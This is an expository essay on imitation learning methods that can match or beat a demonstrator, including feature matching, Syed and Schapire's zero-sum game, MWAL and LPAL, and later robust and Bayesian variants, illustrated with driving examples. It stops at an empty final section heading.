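# Learning policies that outperform the demonstrator: game-theoretic imitation learning and its limits

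## What it means to copy a demonstrator and to beat one

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of a demonstrator doing the task. The demonstrator may be a person, a hand-written program or an earlier model, and most papers call it "the expert" even when it performs badly. Researchers also call imitation learning "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning"; the last name usually implies that the program is not given a score to maximise. Imitation suits tasks that are easy to show and hard to specify. Driving is the standard example, and a car that learns from recorded drives can illustrate all the basic terms.

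### A car that learns from recordings

The car's state at each moment consists of its lane, its speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. The car takes an action, such as steering left, which leads, partly by chance, to the next state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A reward is a number attached to each state, high where things are going well. The return is the total reward that a policy collects. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives an example: with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step forever, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rather than infinity. The states, actions, chances of moving between states, rewards and discount factor make up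 a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

If a designer can write the reward down, the car can learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that, in the simplest versions, each update makes actions that led to high returns more probable and actions that led to low returns less probable. But the reward is hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the things a driver trades off, including following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, speed, and how often to change lanes. They admit that, although they can drive, they could not confidently state a reward for driving well.

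A demonstration avoids the problem. It records the states the demonstrator passed through, usually with the actions taken in them, and we can use it in two main ways.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. It is simple and often works. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, notes that low prediction error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, because success depends on whether the recordings cover the states the policy reaches. If a cloned driving policy slightly misjudges a turn, the car ends up somewhere no demonstrator went, the next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. Cloning can also fail when the learner cannot observe something that influences the demonstrator. In a worked driving example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this leads the cloned policy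 to accelerate at random and earn half the demonstrator's reward. Even a perfect clone of a single driver drives exactly as that driver does, including any bad habits.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually in order to optimise that reward afterwards. But too many rewards fit the same behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour look optimal. The method therefore needs a further assumption about what rewards look like.

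### Rewards as weighted sums of known features

Abbeel and Ng assumed that a designer can list what matters in driving even without knowing how much each item matters. Each item is a feature, a number that one can compute from the state: whether the car is in the right-hand lane, say, or whether it is touching another car. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s. The true reward, the score by which behaviour is finally judged and which the learner never sees, is then a weighted sum R(s) = w · φ(s), with the weights w unknown. The value of a policy π is its expected return, and one line of algebra simplifies it:

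V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step and on every drive, so they can be factored out of the sum and the average. This leaves μ(π), the vector of feature expectations, which lists the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. It has one entry per feature, however long or varied the drives are. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights, so a learner can match the demonstrator's value without learning what the demonstrator wanted.

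The assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it looks. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount, and with a separate feature for every state-action pair, a weighted sum can represent any reward. Later methods, known as moment matching, replace the short list of features with rich classes of functions.

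### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E, which it estimates by averaging over the recordings. It starts from an arbitrary policy and then repeats three operations:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
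2. Use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights.
3. Work out that policy's feature expectations and add it to the collection.

At the end the method mixes the collected policies. Before each drive the car draws one of them at random, with fixed probabilities, and sticks to it for the whole drive. The feature expectations of the mixture are the weighted average of its ingredients', and suitable probabilities bring them within ε of μ_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds. The guarantee then follows:

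|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step uses the convention that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The argument holds even if the algorithm finds the wrong weights, which Abbeel and Ng say may happen.

The absolute value signs mean that the learner can do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire started from this limitation in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), writing that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator "but also almost as badly". The original paper includes one way around the upper limit. A designer may inspect the collected policies and pick one instead of mixing them. At least one of them is no more than ε worse than the demonstrator, and it may be much better.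 But the choice then depends on the designer's judgement, which the recordings don't contain.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the learned policies drove about as well, or as badly, as their demonstrators. The simulated car travelled a highway at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, with five actions and 15 features. One of the two researchers drove it for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The nice demonstrator never collided, and its copy almost never did. The nasty demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collision and its copy 13.3%, and the method had given collisions a positive reward weight.

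Each of those copies came from one short recording, far less than the theory requires. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. The experiment doesn't contradict the formula, which covers the worst case. The experimental success was also only qualitative, because Abbeel and Ng had never specified a true reward for any of the five styles and so had no score to report.

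### Three meanings of "outperform"

If a single demonstrator always performs the same way, "better than the demonstrator" is clear enough once there is a reward. When demonstrations vary, as real recordings do, the phrase can mean at least three things: better than the average demonstration, better than the best one, or better than every one of them on every feature. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, distinguish the first meaning from the third. Brown and colleagues compare against the best demonstration.

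A hypothetical example shows how much copying a demonstrator differs from beating one. Suppose driving has two features, speed and clearance from other cars, and more of each is better. Three people have each recorded a drive, and there are three policies to compare.

| Driver or policy | Speed | Clearance | Value if both count equally | Value if clearance counts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled driver | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
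| Reckless driver | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Timid driver | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Average of the drivers | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Steady policy | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Fast policy | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| All-round policy | 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

A policy that matched the drivers' feature expectations would score exactly the same as the average row, whatever the weights. The steady policy beats the average on both features, so it beats the average under any weights that are not negative. It still loses to the skilled driver by two points when the features count equally, and it doesn't beat every driver on every feature, since even the reckless driver is faster. Someone who reported only the comparison with the average could truthfully say that the policy outperforms its demonstrators, though few passengers would pick it over the skilled driver.

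Bad demonstrations also lower the average that a learner has to beat. If we add ten more recordings by the timid driver and weight all recordings equally, the average drops from 5.5 to about 3.2, and a car scoring 4 now beats it. Ziebart and colleagues point out more generally that when the quality of demonstrations varies widely, a policy can match or beat the average and still do poorly compared with the good demonstrations.

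The fast policy beats the best demonstration if speed and clearance count equally, but loses if clearance counts for 90%. Only the all-round policy avoids this reversal, because it is at least as good as each driver on every feature and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. Ziebart and colleagues prove that such a policy does no worse than the demonstrator under any non-negative weights, even if every driver had different weights in mind. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses the same notion, stated in costs: the learner's drive must have a lower cost than the recorded one on every cost feature. Often no policy meets this standard. If one driver is very fast and another extremely careful, there may be no way to drive that is both.

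Each of these comparisons needs a standard. Showing that a policy beat the best demonstration requires the true reward, or at least its weights. Pareto dominance requires only a list of features and agreement about which direction is good for each, but it doesn't account for anything missing from the list. If passenger comfort isn't listed, the all-round policy may give a very uncomfortable ride. The choice of standard can also reverse the conclusion. A copy of Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver that hit fewer cars would be worse by the demonstrator's standard and better by almost anyone else's.

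### Whether imitation is supposed to do this at all

Many people in the field would say that imitation learning isn't meant to beat the demonstrator. In their November survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that the learning agent is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". They defend imitation because it allows decisions to be made without the human present, and because a trained network can replace a slow algorithmic demonstrator, using a fraction of the computation and handling larger problems. They note as exceptions some methods that try to correct a poor demonstrator instead of reproducing it.

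This seems right as a description of what most methods aim at. Cloning and feature matching both aim to match the demonstrator, so a learner that does better has, strictly speaking, missed its target. But this does not limit what a learner can achieve from demonstrations, and the survey itself allows that optimising an inferred reward may give superior performance. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that designers impose the limit themselves when they assume, without checking, that their data is optimal. It adds that data from mediocre demonstrators is much cheaper to get.

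According to Brown and colleagues, a learner that can work out what a poor demonstrator was trying to do ought in principle to do it better. Recordings alone do not settle what the demonstrator was trying to do, so Brown and colleagues also use a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Syed and Schapire had earlier asked the designer only which features are good and which are bad. They used this information to set up a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. One player chooses how the car drives, while the other chooses the weights on the features and tries to make the car look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator.

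## A proof that the learner can match or beat the demonstrator in the worst case

In Syed and Schapire's game, the learner chooses a policy first, and the adversary sees it before picking the feature weights. The adversary represents the designer's ignorance of the true reward. A policy that does well under the worst weights does at least as well under the true ones.

### The players and the payoff

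The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, which means drawing one policy at random before each drive, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Here every policy in the draw is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. The adversary chooses a list of nonnegative weights w that add up to one. Each feature lies between −1 and 1.

The learner's payoff is its own value minus the demonstrator's. The game value v* is the best payoff that the learner can guarantee:

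v* = max_ψ min_w [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

The learner compares each mixed policy with the demonstrator under the weights that make the policy look worst, then chooses the mixed policy whose worst case is best.

The inner step is easier than it looks. The payoff is a weighted average of the differences between learner and demonstrator, one difference per feature, and a weighted average is never lower than the smallest number in it. So the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the feature where the learner compares least well. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, uses this fact to simplify the formula, with i running over the features:

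v* = max_ψ minᵢ [ μᵢ(ψ) − μ_E,ᵢ ]

v* is therefore the largest margin by which one mixed policy can beat the demonstrator on every feature at once. It is positive exactly when some mixed policy collects strictly more of every feature than the demonstrator.

Requiring the weights to add up to one only fixes the scale and excludes a reward of zero everywhere. Requiring them to be non-negative matters much more. This sign assumption means the designer must know whether more of each feature is better or worse, and must enter bad features, such as a count of crashes, with a minus sign. The designer needn't know how much any feature matters. If the adversary could also use negative weights, it could turn any surplus over the demonstrator into a loss, and the learner could do no better than copy the demonstrator.

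Adding a feature can lower v* but never raise it, because it gives the adversary another option. With only one feature, the learner can maximise that feature.

### Why the game value is never negative

The learner commits to a policy first, and the adversary responds with full knowledge of it, so it isn't obvious that the learner can even match the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire prove that it can in four steps.

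1. Write the game as a table with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. Each entry is that policy's total for the feature minus the demonstrator's. The table is finite, though for five actions and 100 states it has about 10⁷⁰ columns. Each player chooses probabilities, the learner over columns and the adversary over rows (non-negative weights that sum to one are probabilities). In such a game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not affect the value, so v* = min_w max_ψ [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ].
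2. Now the adversary commits first. Once it has fixed w, the reward is known and the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the learner has one available.
3. The demonstrator, whether or not it randomises, also follows some policy in the same decision process, and no policy earns more than the optimal one. The learner's best payoff against w is therefore at least zero.
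4. This holds for every w, including the adversary's favourite. Hence v* ≥ 0.

If the learner could use any policy at all, there would be a shorter argument: copy the demonstrator and collect a payoff of zero. Syed and Schapire needed the longer one because their learner mixes deterministic policies, while a demonstrator may randomise from moment to moment. But the longer proof also gives a second way to understand v*. After the swap, the learner's best reply earns the optimal value for w, so

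v* = min_w [ optimal value under w − demonstrator's value under w ]

v* is the demonstrator's smallest shortfall from optimal across all permitted weights. It is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under some permitted weights.

The third step assumes that the learner and the demonstrator face the same decision process. If a human driver can see brake lights that the car's camera misses, the driver might outperform every policy the car could follow, in which case the proof fails.

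### A worked example with two features

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so that feature totals lie between −10 and 10, and suppose there are three deterministic policies, with feature expectations (6,2), (2,6) and (3,3). The demonstrator follows the third. The game table is then:

| Difference from a demonstrator at (3,3) | Policy (6,2) | Policy (2,6) | Policy (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | +3 | −1 | 0 |
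| Second feature | −1 | +3 | 0 |

Either of the first two policies alone can do worse than the demonstrator, because the adversary can put all the weight on the feature where that policy trails by 1. An equal mix of the two has feature expectations (4,4) and beats the demonstrator by 1 on both features. The learner can't guarantee more than that, because if the adversary weights the features equally, the three policies have payoffs of 1, 1 and 0, and no mixture of them exceeds 1, so v* = 1.

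Suppose the demonstrator is at (4,4), perhaps because it tosses a coin between the first two policies. Under equal weights no policy earns more than 4, so v* = 0, even though the demonstrator is suboptimal under all other weights. For example, if only the first feature matters, it earns 4 when it could have earned 6.

The game therefore guarantees improvement only over demonstrators that some mixed policy beats on every feature, not over all suboptimal ones. A driver who could increase both speed and clearance gives the learner a guaranteed gain, but one who trades them off efficiently does not, even if the trade-off is peculiar. v* is also zero if the demonstrator already achieves the maximum on one feature, however bad the rest of its behaviour. This is why Syed's simulated car did not slow down for traffic after watching a driver who always went at top speed. The learner may still improve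 on the other features, but v* does not guarantee it.

The best mixed policy also depends on the units of the features. Syed shows that a change such as recording a car's speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour can alter it. In the example with the demonstrator at (3,3), halving all the numbers for the first feature changes the best mix from one half of each policy to 7/12 of the first and 5/12 of the second. Measured in the original units, the learner moves from (4,4) to about (4.3, 3.7). Rescaling can't change whether v* is positive, because a policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature does so in any units, but it does change how the learner divides its gains. A designer who claims to know only the signs of the weights therefore also makes an assumption about their relative importance by choosing units, perhaps unintentionally.

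### The guarantee and its errors

In practice the learner has only estimates to work with. Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings it happens to receive, their method returns a mixed policy ψ with

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one sets only a lower limit on the learner's performance relative to the demonstrator's. Solving the game also gives an estimate of v*, and so of the guaranteed gain, without knowledge of the true reward.

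The error ε has several sources, which Syed and Schapire combine as

ε = 3ε′ + 2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

The first term, ε′, covers the error from having a limited number of recordings and from running the solver, a multiplicative-weights algorithm, for a limited number of rounds. The learner also estimates its own policies' feature expectations imperfectly (ε_F) and finds only a nearly optimal policy in each round (ε_P). Recordings stop after a finite time (ε_H), but discounting makes this a small problem. At γ = 0.9, 47 steps are enough to bring ε_H down to 0.1.

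More data or computing reduces all of these but not ε_R, the largest gap in any state between the true reward and the closest permitted weighted sum of the features. At γ = 0.9 the formula multiplies that gap by 20, so a gap of 0.05 can mean a loss of 1, which is the entire margin in the example. I would trust the guarantee most where the feature list is short and undisputed.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the initial draw. In the example, the learner follows (6,2) on half of its drives and (2,6) on the other half. If only the second feature matters, the (6,2) drives earn 2, less than the demonstrator's 3. As with Abbeel and Ng's mixture, at least one policy in the mix satisfies the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights. Syed shows how to convert the mix into a single policy that has the same value but randomises in each state instead of at the start.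 The guarantee for this policy still holds only on average.

### Playing without a demonstrator

The game still makes sense if nobody has recorded anything. Set μ_E to zero, and the learner maximises its own worst-case value:

max_ψ min_w [ w · μ(ψ) ]

Syed calls the result the "maximally conservative" policy. In the two-feature example it is again the equal mix, with a worst-case value of 4.

Suppose a demonstrator is at (5,3), a mixture of three parts of the first policy to one part of the second. No mixture beats it on both features, so v* = 0 and the learner must also choose (5,3). Without the recordings, it would choose (4,4). The learner therefore copies the demonstrator's trade-off between the features, which helps if the demonstrator had good reasons for it.

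Removing the demonstrator also makes the outcome depend on where each feature's zero is set. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, explain that worst-case planning needs a reference point because a feature's zero is usually arbitrary. Adding 0.2 to the first feature in every state raises each policy's total for that feature by 2. The best worst-case mix then moves from (4,4) to (3,5), measured in the original numbers, although the task is the same. With a demonstrator, the extra 2 is added to both the learner's total and the demonstrator's, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

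### Is planning for the worst reward too cautious?

Syed and Schapire justify the adversary by arguing that maximising for the worst case is appropriate because the true weights are unknown. This is a little hasty, since not knowing the weights is no reason to expect the worst ones. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, find that maximising worst-case value generally leads to conservative policies. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give the examples of a car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids a patch of red floor in case it is lava.

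These objections apply most strongly to the version without a demonstrator. In the original game, a car that refused to merge would score worse than a demonstrator who merged, at least under weights that favour progress, and the adversary would pick those weights. The demonstrator's performance therefore limits how cautious the learner can be.

However, the original game uses the recordings only as a benchmark and does not use them to infer what the driver values. A driver who keeps giving up speed for clearance probably cares about clearance, yet the adversary can still put all the weight on speed. This is sensible if the driver's competence is unknown, but it discards useful information if the driver is known to be competent. Several later methods try to recover some of that information.

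### Later changes to the game

Regan and Boutilier compare the learner with the best policy for whichever reward the adversary picks, rather than with a demonstrator, and minimise the largest shortfall, called regret. A policy is therefore not penalised for doing badly under a reward that makes every policy do badly. In their experiments, a program started with upper and lower bounds on each reward and used answers to yes-or-no questions to narrow them. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the regret method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policies also had much smaller shortfalls under the true reward than policies chosen to maximise worst-case value. Part of this advantage came from better questions, and regret takes considerably longer to compute than worst-case value.

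*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the demonstrations to restrict the adversary to rewards under which the demonstrator is within some tolerance of optimal. The learner then maximises its own worst-case value, without subtracting the demonstrator's. In the paper's example, the demonstrator takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one possible reward and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. Syed and Schapire's learner must stay on the top route, because switching would lose 10 under the first reward. With a tolerance of 25, both rewards remain possible, and Huang and colleagues' learner takes the bottom route. This raises its worst-case value from 70 to 90, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the demonstrator.

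They had to drop the subtraction for the restriction to have any effect. In the original game, v* is the demonstrator's smallest shortfall across all permitted weights, so removing only the weights with large shortfalls does not change it.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) build a similar set of rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. The designer declares how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, and the method discards any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed that limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays in it as long as the declared limits are correct. Kim and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied demonstrators, the set can identify rewards that make the best policy optimal even when nobody demonstrated anything close to it. They don't plan against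 an adversary, but an adversary could be restricted to choosing rewards from their set. The designer would then need to know how far from optimal each demonstrator may be, rather than which features are good.

A designer can also use a rough idea of the reward. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) penalizes the adversary for moving away from a prior guess, and its formulation reduces to the earlier game if the penalty is removed. With the penalty, the goal is to find a learner that does at least as well as the demonstrator under a reward close to the guess, so a bad guess can undermine the comparison under the true reward.

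#### Starting from a written reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a reward that a designer has written for a training environment, and treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted there. Their method infers a probability distribution over the true reward weights, draws samples from it, and plans for the worst sample. In their test, a designer wrote a reward for a map of dirt and grass, and the robot then had to navigate a map that also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot mostly avoided it because the training map gave no evidence about lava's value. Of the reference points they tried, the feature totals from the training map worked best, so behaviour that was good in training played much the same role as the demonstrator in Syed and Schapire's game. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, "like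 a giant pot of gold".

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also begin with a written reward, together with a reference policy. Their adversary may choose any reward that has a given correlation with the written one in the situations the reference policy visits. They prove a lower bound on the learner's improvement over the reference policy. The bound rises with the written reward the learner collects and falls as its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits, since elsewhere the correlation places no limit on the adversary.

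One variant brings back non-negative weights on known features. In simulations, it had the best worst-case results when the feature list was right. When the true reward depended on features missing from the list, its performance fell, while that of the general version barely declined.

#### Replacing the adversary with probabilities

Brown, Niekum and Petrik remove the adversary and use a probability distribution over rewards, which they can infer from demonstrations. Their method, BROIL, maximises

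λ · (average payoff) + (1 − λ) · (average payoff over the worst few per cent of rewards)

The payoff can still be the learner's value minus the demonstrator's. The designer sets λ between 0 (full caution) and 1 (indifference to risk).

The original game offered no gain over the demonstrator at (4,4). Suppose the evidence now gives a 90% chance that only the first feature matters and a 10% chance that only the second does. The policy at (6,2) then gains 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1, an average gain of 1.6. If the cautious term covers the worst 5% of rewards, BROIL picks that policy when λ exceeds 5/9 and otherwise stays at (4,4). At (6,2), the learner beats the demonstrator on average, even though no policy dominates the demonstrator, but it has a 10% chance of doing worse.

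In a small grid world with one ambiguous demonstration, BROIL had better average and worst-case results than LPAL, a linear-programming method for Syed and Schapire's game. LPAL was optimised to match the demonstrator's feature totals and produced a highly random policy that was sometimes slow to finish. But Brown, Niekum and Petrik scored both methods under the reward distribution BROIL had optimised for, which favours BROIL, so we can't tell from this test which would do better if that distribution were wrong.

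*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and to environments whose dynamics the learner doesn't know. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead targets a return within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ under the inferred distribution over rewards. This is more ambitious than matching a demonstrator, but a learner that achieves it may still do worse than the demonstrator under rewards that are unlikely under that distribution.

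## How the game is solved and what it costs

The game has one column for every deterministic policy. With five actions and 100 states, that is about 10⁷⁰ columns, and each additional state multiplies the number by five. The textbook way to solve a zero-sum game is with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Here the program would need a variable for every column, more than any computer can store. Syed and Schapire instead created MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning) by adapting a multiplicative-weights algorithm that Schapire and Yoav Freund had designed for games with very large tables.

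For a given set of weights, MWAL needs only the best column of the table, so it never builds the whole table. Finding that column is an ordinary planning problem, because fixed weights define a known reward. The learner then computes the column's entries, which are the policy's feature expectations, by solving one system of linear equations per feature. The work in both steps depends on the number of states, not the number of policies.

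MWAL starts with equal weights on the k features and runs for T rounds, a number fixed in advance. Each round has three steps:

1. Plan the best policy for the current weights.
2. Work out that policy's lead over the demonstrator on each feature, which may be negative.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power [(1 − γ) × lead + 2]/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Then rescale the weights to add up to one.

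Because β is less than 1, a large lead shrinks a weight more than a small lead does. The weights therefore shift towards the features on which the learner leads least, much as an adversary would shift them. The algorithm outputs a mixed policy that gives each of the T planned policies probability 1/T.

### Two rounds of the worked example

In the earlier example with the demonstrator at (3,3), setting T = 100 makes β about 0.895. The first two rounds go as follows.

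| Round | Weights | Value of (6,2) | Value of (2,6) | Value of (3,3) | Policy chosen | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | (6,2), breaking a tie | +3, −1 |
| 2 | (0.497, 0.503) | 3.99 | 4.01 | 3.00 | (2,6) | −1, +3 |

The first policy leads the demonstrator by 3 on the first feature and trails by 1 on the second, so a little weight moves to the second feature, enough to make (2,6) the better policy. In the second round the lead and the deficit swap features, so the weights return to one half each and the cycle repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has planned each policy 50 times. The mixture's feature expectations are (4,4), which beats the demonstrator by 1, the full value of the game.

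No single round found this answer. The average works because of a short argument, which Syed gives in full with all the approximation errors included:

- The learner replies optimally to each round's weights, so its weighted lead in that round is at least v*. In the table it is 1 in the first round and about 1.01 in the second.
- Multiplicative weights guarantee that the average of these weighted leads is not much larger than the average lead on the learner's worst feature. The difference is at most of order √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ).
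- The mixture's lead on a feature is the average of the rounds' leads on it. Its worst lead is therefore at least v* minus that difference.

### How many rounds and demonstrations

Syed and Schapire prove that the following numbers of rounds T and recorded trajectories m are sufficient:

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

The driving simulator had three features. With a discount factor of 0.9, ε′ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give 495 rounds and 958 trajectories. But ε′ enters the total error ε three times, so the learner could fall 3 short of the demonstrator's value plus v*, even if every other source of error were zero. An error of 3 would more than cancel the margin of 1 in the worked example. Reducing the total error to 1 takes 4,450 rounds and 8,618 trajectories, about nine times as many of each.

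These are worst-case figures, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the worked example, with two features and 100 rounds, the formula gives a maximum total error of about 5.3, but the actual error was zero.

MWAL's bound on the number of rounds grows with ln k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's grows roughly with k ln k. Increasing the number of features from 3 to 3,000 at the same settings raises the MWAL bound about sevenfold and Abbeel and Ng's about three-thousandfold. Both methods do the same heavy computation in each round, so needing fewer rounds saves substantial computation when there are many features.

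For the 15-feature case that needed about 19,000 demonstrations under Abbeel and Ng's formula, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 11,500 at a total error of 1, and the gap widens with more features. However, Syed and Schapire credit this saving to a tighter analysis, which they believe applies to Abbeel and Ng's method too, so it may not be an advantage of their own algorithm. The analysis is tighter because the weights add up to one, which means the learner only has to estimate each feature accurately by itself, rather than keep the combined error across all features small.

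Halving ε′ takes four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rate slow and prove a faster one for a related method, whose error falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Unlike ε′, their error measures how far the learner's distribution over whole trajectories is from the demonstrator's, beyond what the chosen class of rewards makes unavoidable. They also allow weights of either sign, so the result shows how quickly a learner can come to resemble the demonstrator but doesn't guarantee that the learner will outperform it.

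### When the learner doesn't know how the world responds

To plan, the learner needs the probabilities of moving between states, which we have so far assumed it knows. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate them from the demonstrator's trajectories. The learner keeps its estimates for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often and models every other pair as leading to a "dead state". A plan that strays from what the demonstrator often did therefore looks bad in the model, regardless of how well it would actually work.

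This caution preserves the guarantee up to a small extra error but requires far more data. With 100 states, five actions, an extra error of order 1 and 95% confidence, the leading term in the bound is about 11.5 million trajectories, ignoring an unspecified constant.

It also limits what the learner can improve. If a driver always does the same thing in each state, the familiar pairs include only one action per state, and the learner can avoid the dead state only by copying the driver exactly. If the driver sometimes brakes behind a lorry and sometimes overtakes, the learner can learn to make that choice better. It can't discover overtaking from a driver who never tried it, even if overtaking would clearly score better on the listed features. To go beyond recombining familiar actions, the learner needs a model of the environment from another source, or permission to experiment.

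### One linear program instead of many rounds

If the transition probabilities are known, the learner can also skip the rounds. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, describe a policy by how often it does each thing instead of listing policies. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The total for each feature is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the whole game becomes one linear program, which they call LPAL:

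maximise B, subject to

Σₛ,ₐ φᵢ(s) x(s,a) − μ_E,ᵢ ≥ B for every feature i

Σₐ x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ x(s′,a) P(s | s′,a) for every state s

x(s,a) ≥ 0

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′,a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s. The first constraint makes B the learner's smallest lead on any feature, so the maximum of B is v*. The second requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. For 100 states and five actions, the program has 501 variables instead of 10⁷⁰ columns. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state, so the output is a single policy rather than a mixture.

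LPAL is also fast. Syed and colleagues tested it on gridworlds, simulated square maps whose regions served as features, and timed how long each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's value. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds and the fastest version of MWAL took about 19 minutes. On a 256 × 256 grid with 64 features, the times were 10 and 24 minutes. The demonstrator was already optimal, so no method could outperform it in these tests.

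With poor demonstrators, MWAL did better. Syed and colleagues built three simulated drivers, each of them perfect on one feature (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre on the other two. They then scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly chosen sets of weights. For the fast driver, the average was 8.25 for the demonstrator, 8.84 for LPAL and 9.83 for MWAL. The order was the same for the other two drivers. (If the weights had added up to one, no policy could have averaged more than about 6.7 on the stated feature scales, so the scores must use a different scale. The ranking doesn't depend on it.)

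Each driver already had the maximum on one feature, so v* was zero, and the theoretical guarantee that both methods share did not ensure any improvement over the driver. Any policy that kept that maximum and did at least as well as the driver on the other features solved LPAL's linear program. The driver's own policy was one such solution, and LPAL's objective does not rank better policies above it. MWAL's weights on the other features shrink but never reach zero, so improving those features still raises the value of each round's plan.

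Syed suggests a more general explanation, that MWAL tends towards solutions that maximise the smallest lead, then the next smallest, and so on. He proves this only under technical conditions, and offers it as speculation about the driving results. If the leads in the ideal solution all differ, which is one of these conditions, the last round's policy satisfies the guarantee by itself once T is large enough. The worked example doesn't meet this condition because both leads are 1, and its last policy, (2,6), trails the demonstrator on the first feature.

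### Policy gradients for large problems

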